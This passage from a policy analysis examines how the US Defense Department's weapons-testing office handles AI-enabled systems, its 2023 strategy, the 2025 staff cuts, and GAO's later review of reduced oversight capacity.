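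A weapon program that uses a generative model must still follow the general rules on operational testing and the software manual, but the AI manual's specific requirements, such as the independent dataset and drift monitoring, do not apply to it. The testing office could insist on similar measures before approving the test plan of a program on its oversight list, but it would have to work out the method each time. The chief information officer's 2026 instruction helps a little by requiring organizations to set performance benchmarks for AI-enabled capabilities and monitor them continuously in use.

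Deleting the exclusion would not solve the problem. A company may have trained its language model on so much text that testers cannot rule out overlap with their questions. Many requests have no single correct answer, so testers cannot calculate recall as they would for a target detector. People also use these models for tasks the developers never trained them for, and testers would have to find out which of those the models can do reliably.

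### The case for faster testing

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed reforms three months after the manuals came out. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, recommends that program offices, testers and operators start talking early and keep revising their performance measures as the system and its missions evolve. In its announcement, CNAS (2025) called for "agile and iterative" testing that matches the pace of the technology.

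The AI manual already requires much of this. Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding, and programs must list the measures they will need to evaluate again. The think tank also wants the measures themselves to change. That makes sense if a measure has little to do with success in the field. But a program could also drop a measure because its system did badly on it, so testers should report both the old and new measures for a while.

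CNAS is more practical than the manual on several points. It wants the offices in charge of ethical principles to share case studies and work with engineers to turn words like "equitability" into quantities that testers can measure. It also wants the department to supply common, validated simulation tools, so that each program doesn't have to build its own. Safety rules for test ranges would reflect the lower risk to human life from testing uncrewed systems.

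The two documents differ most on which systems need special treatment. The manual defines an AI-enabled system as one that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, which could include software that testers have understood for decades. CNAS would instead identify systems by the features that make them hard to test or maintain, and require companies by contract to disclose where those features occur. This would help testers find "hidden AI" that a supplier has not mentioned. It would also save effort on familiar software, but someone would have to keep the list of features up to date.

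Neither approach removes the pressure to cut testing short. Jack Shanahan, the department's first AI chief, warned at the launch that fielding AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of China would be "risky", because troops would discover in battle that systems did not work as intended. Automated tests and shared simulations can shorten each round of testing, but they save much less time on trials with real crews, which still need people, equipment and a place to run them.

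## What was delivered, and what happened after the 2025 staff cuts

The 2023 plan set yearly targets through fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The testing office described its progress in a chapter of each annual report for fiscal 2023 and 2024. Before fiscal 2025 ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered most of the office's civilian staff removed.

### Planned and reported work

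For the fourth pillar, the main targets compare with the work that DOT&E reported as follows:

| Product | 2023 target | Reported for 2023 | 2024 target | Reported for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on digital twins | Case studies, draft guide | One pilot started, another carried out | Published manual | Workshop, study of maturity and costs |
| Research agenda for testing AI | Use case, list of gaps | Literature review, research projects | Action plan with resources | Software platform with worked examples, workshop on trust |
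| Manual on assessing AI | Draft | Best-practices guide | Final guidance, demonstration on a program | Policy ready to publish |
| Guidance on software factories | Updated guide | Prototype that rates a factory's maturity | Coursework and examples | Policy on software testing ready to publish |
| Directory of software test tools | Outline | None listed | Draft | Repository set up |
| Guidance on generating tests | Published guidance | Study of code analysis tools, demonstration of automatic test generation | Coursework and examples | None listed |

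The office came closest to meeting its targets in its policy work. The binding manuals on software and AI came out in December 2024, ten weeks after the fiscal year ended. But the 2024 target for AI also required a demonstration on a real AI-enabled program, and the office did not report one.

DOT&E made less progress on digital twins. The department's modeling manual came out without the separate guidance on twins that Guertin had planned. DOT&E had also scheduled a workshop for fiscal 2023 to agree on research needs and criteria for using twins, but it reported holding one in fiscal 2024, after the pilots had begun.

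The first pilot was meant to help develop a standard way to recalibrate twins with data from real operations. In the second, the office used machine learning to look for differences between twins and the equipment they represent. This is promising because an automatic check could help engineers find the parts of a twin that no longer match the weapon. But the office did not report which equipment it used, how large the differences were or how many the software missed.

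The literature review found that companies and universities had concentrated on collecting data and training models. They had also built many tools for detecting drift, attacking models and explaining their output, but DOT&E concluded that there was still too little information to evaluate AI systems' operational and ethical performance. For example, an off-the-shelf tool might detect that the hypothetical drone detector's images have changed without showing whether its crew can still do the mission.

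The two chapters contain 13 entries for work under the fourth pillar, and none names a weapon program on which testers used a new method. Most describe prototypes, pilots, studies or meetings. Two entries from 2024 seem closest to everyday use. One is the repository, where test teams can find and compare software testing tools. The other is a system that DOT&E described as extracting vulnerabilities from a software bill of materials and linking them to known ways of exploiting them. Red teams, the testers who play the attacker, could use it to decide where to start.

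The second pillar's statistical tools were at a similar stage. In 2023 the office built a prototype that uses earlier test results to work out how much more testing is needed, and in 2024 it reported an application that adjusts a test as data come in. It did not name a program that used either tool. The chapters are short summaries and may leave out some uses, but GAO reviewed eight programs and also found no plans to use digital twins for iterative testing.

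### A missing update and a weaker goal

The 2024 update to the plan was supposed to set agreed measures of progress and a timeline for the goals. The chapter for fiscal 2024 doesn't mention an update. DOT&E still referred readers to the April 2023 plan and listed no agreed measures, so its account doesn't show how many programs were using credible digital twins or whether the number was rising. The update was due in a year when the office had an acting director and then a new one, which may partly explain its absence from the chapter.

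The office also changed one of its goals. In April 2023, the fourth pillar called for "continuous tracking and mitigation of any degradation of operational performance" where troops are deployed. In the annual report for fiscal 2023, DOT&E replaced this with "processes and capabilities to enable dynamic testing and monitoring" of programs in use. If fielded radars became less reliable, for example, meeting the original goal would require someone to notice and act on the problem. The office could claim to have met the new goal by setting up a monitoring process, even if the radars kept getting worse.

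The chapter does not explain the change. The new wording may be more realistic, since the testing office does not own or repair fielded weapons. But the change also removed the only goal under this pillar that described a result for the troops rather than an improvement in testing.

### The May 2025 reorganization

Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025 in a Department of Defense memorandum titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. The office would keep the duties required by law, with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The other civilians would receive layoff notices within seven days and go on leave. Contracting officers also had seven days to end contracts that supplied the office with staff,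 although the office could ask for new contractors after 60 days. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, took over the director's duties.

The order to drop non-statutory work threatened much of the strategy, because the law does not require pilot projects with digital twins or a directory of software tools.

Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year without giving a breakdown. Most of that would have to come from contractors and other spending rather than civilian salaries. The office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Cutting 76 people would save about $23 million a year even if each cost $300,000.

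Press reports in 2025 described a cut of more than half the office. GAO's later figures put the cut among civilians higher, at 76% of authorized positions, or 72% of the people in post. Military Times (2026) reported that staffing then partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. But the 30 civilians and 15 military staff in Hegseth's order also total 45, so there may have been no recovery.

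The reorganization eliminated two directorates. One handled "strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies", as Military Times reported, and the other covered networks, space and missile defense. The first probably ran Guertin's strategy, judging by its name, though GAO's published summary does not identify the unit responsible. The office created new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most of its other units.

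The office also lost its deputy directors, who belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of career officials. They had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Less senior staff without supervisory authority took on their roles on top of their own jobs. The loss of rank matters for the strategy because the office had to persuade the services to carry out the plan.

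### GAO's review of the cuts

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the reorganization at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It compared the testing office's structure and staffing before and after the memorandum, and interviewed officials from that office, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's human resources provider. It also examined documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that analyzes test data for the testing office under contract.

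GAO concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, said they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They believed this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office had particular gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and protection against it.

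The interruption of the institute's contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. The office had wanted, under its second pillar, secure shared stores of test data that testers could search easily. Two years later, the office still depended on a contractor's repository, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own.

The oversight list shrank along with the staff. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to Military Times, but fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense treated 173 as the number before the removals, but DOT&E gives it as the total on 30 September 2025, after the removals. The watchdog group POGO counted a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because it used lists from different dates.

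The drop of 92 includes weapons that had finished testing, programs that had ended or merged into one entry, and weapons that the office decided no longer needed its oversight. GAO's public summary does not give the number in each group, so the effect of the staff shortage on the list remains unclear.

The workload per person rose even though the list got shorter. Before the cuts, the office had about 2.5 listed programs for every civilian on staff. With 173 programs, it would have 5.8 for each of 30 civilians, or 3.8 if it actually had 45. These rough averages include administrative staff and leave out military staff, but they support the action officers' complaint.

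Oversight is thinnest for programs on the fast "middle tier" route. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Military Times reported that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's oversight list as of February 2026. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live fire testing. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

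GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts. Much of its evidence is the judgment of staff whose own workload had grown, although the lost data access and the staffing figures don't depend on their opinions. The lack of a known failure is weak reassurance, because the cuts were still recent and an office with fewer experts is less likely to find and document a failure.

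Most of the Pentagon's published case for the cuts is in Hegseth's memorandum. The Pentagon gave GAO technical comments but no formal rebuttal. After questions from Congress, the testing office began its own analysis of its workforce and workload. Congress had separately demanded a report on how the reorganization affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had missed the report's 60-day deadline, according to Military Times.

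In a letter dated 12 August 2026 and released by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They asked 26 questions, including what analysis supported the claimed savings and how the department would test weapons that had left the list. They also cited the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. In their view, GAO's findings showed the department was not meeting this requirement.

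### What the office kept

Quade signed the annual report for fiscal 2025 in March 2026. Unlike the two previous reports, it lists no chapter on the 2023 plan in its table of contents, but many of Guertin's ideas remain. DOT&E still wants to combine evidence from a weapon's whole life and to check simulations continuously. It plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software to reveal problems early. It also recommends collecting data on reliability and cybersecurity after fielding, much like the continuous evaluation in the fourth pillar.

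DOT&E now uses these ideas to support the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, part of an overhaul of weapons buying that Hegseth announced in November 2025. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," Hegseth said, as quoted by Military Times. He added that the department meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. DOT&E proposes to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It would also use data from troops operating the first usable versions of a product.

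This could give testers the early access and steady flow of data that Guertin wanted. But their judgment could become less independent if they rely on tests that the contractor designed. Relying on data from early use also raises a safety problem, because troops already depend on the weapon when they discover its faults.

The year's test results show little about the effect of the cuts, because the fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order. The office called its share of adequate tests, 16 of 26, comparable to the previous nine years. The weapons themselves did worse than usual on two of the three main measures:

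| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The numbers for 2025 are too small to establish a trend. If each weapon still had the earlier 53% chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective in about one year in five. The office also could not fully judge at least one of these qualities in 10 of its 28 system reports because early testing produced too little data. That problem could become more common if the department fields weapons faster.

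According to the report, DOT&E plans to study gaps in expertise across the department after "recent T&E workforce reductions". The report lists software integration and data analysis among the skills needed to test AI. The office had been trying to build up such skills under the fifth pillar, and it hosted 45 summer interns in 2024, up from 29 the year before.

### New leadership and testing duties

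The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as director in December 2025. She had led the advanced computing branch of the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025). She took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*.

According to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025), Henninger promised at her confirmation hearing to press for "automation everywhere", though not at the expense of live testing. Automation could help a small staff process more data. In fiscal 2024 the office had already set up a cloud system and begun investigating whether large language models could speed up its evaluations. But someone still has to decide whether a test was realistic enough, and the action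 officers' main complaint was a lack of expertise for such decisions.

The director's legal duties to approve test plans and report on major programs have not changed. Neither the acquisition strategy nor Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to speed up military use of AI can override them. As of July 2026, the promised overhaul of test policy had not produced amended manuals on software, AI or simulation. For now, the written rules on continuous evaluation are stricter than in 2022, but the office has far fewer people to check that programs follow them.

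Outsiders also find it harder to check the office's work. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. Warren and Norcross objected that the reports were unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version. Terrill (2026) wrote in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had pulled all its public reports, but POGO could still open the files on 17 August using their direct web addresses. POGO has since posted links to them on its own site.
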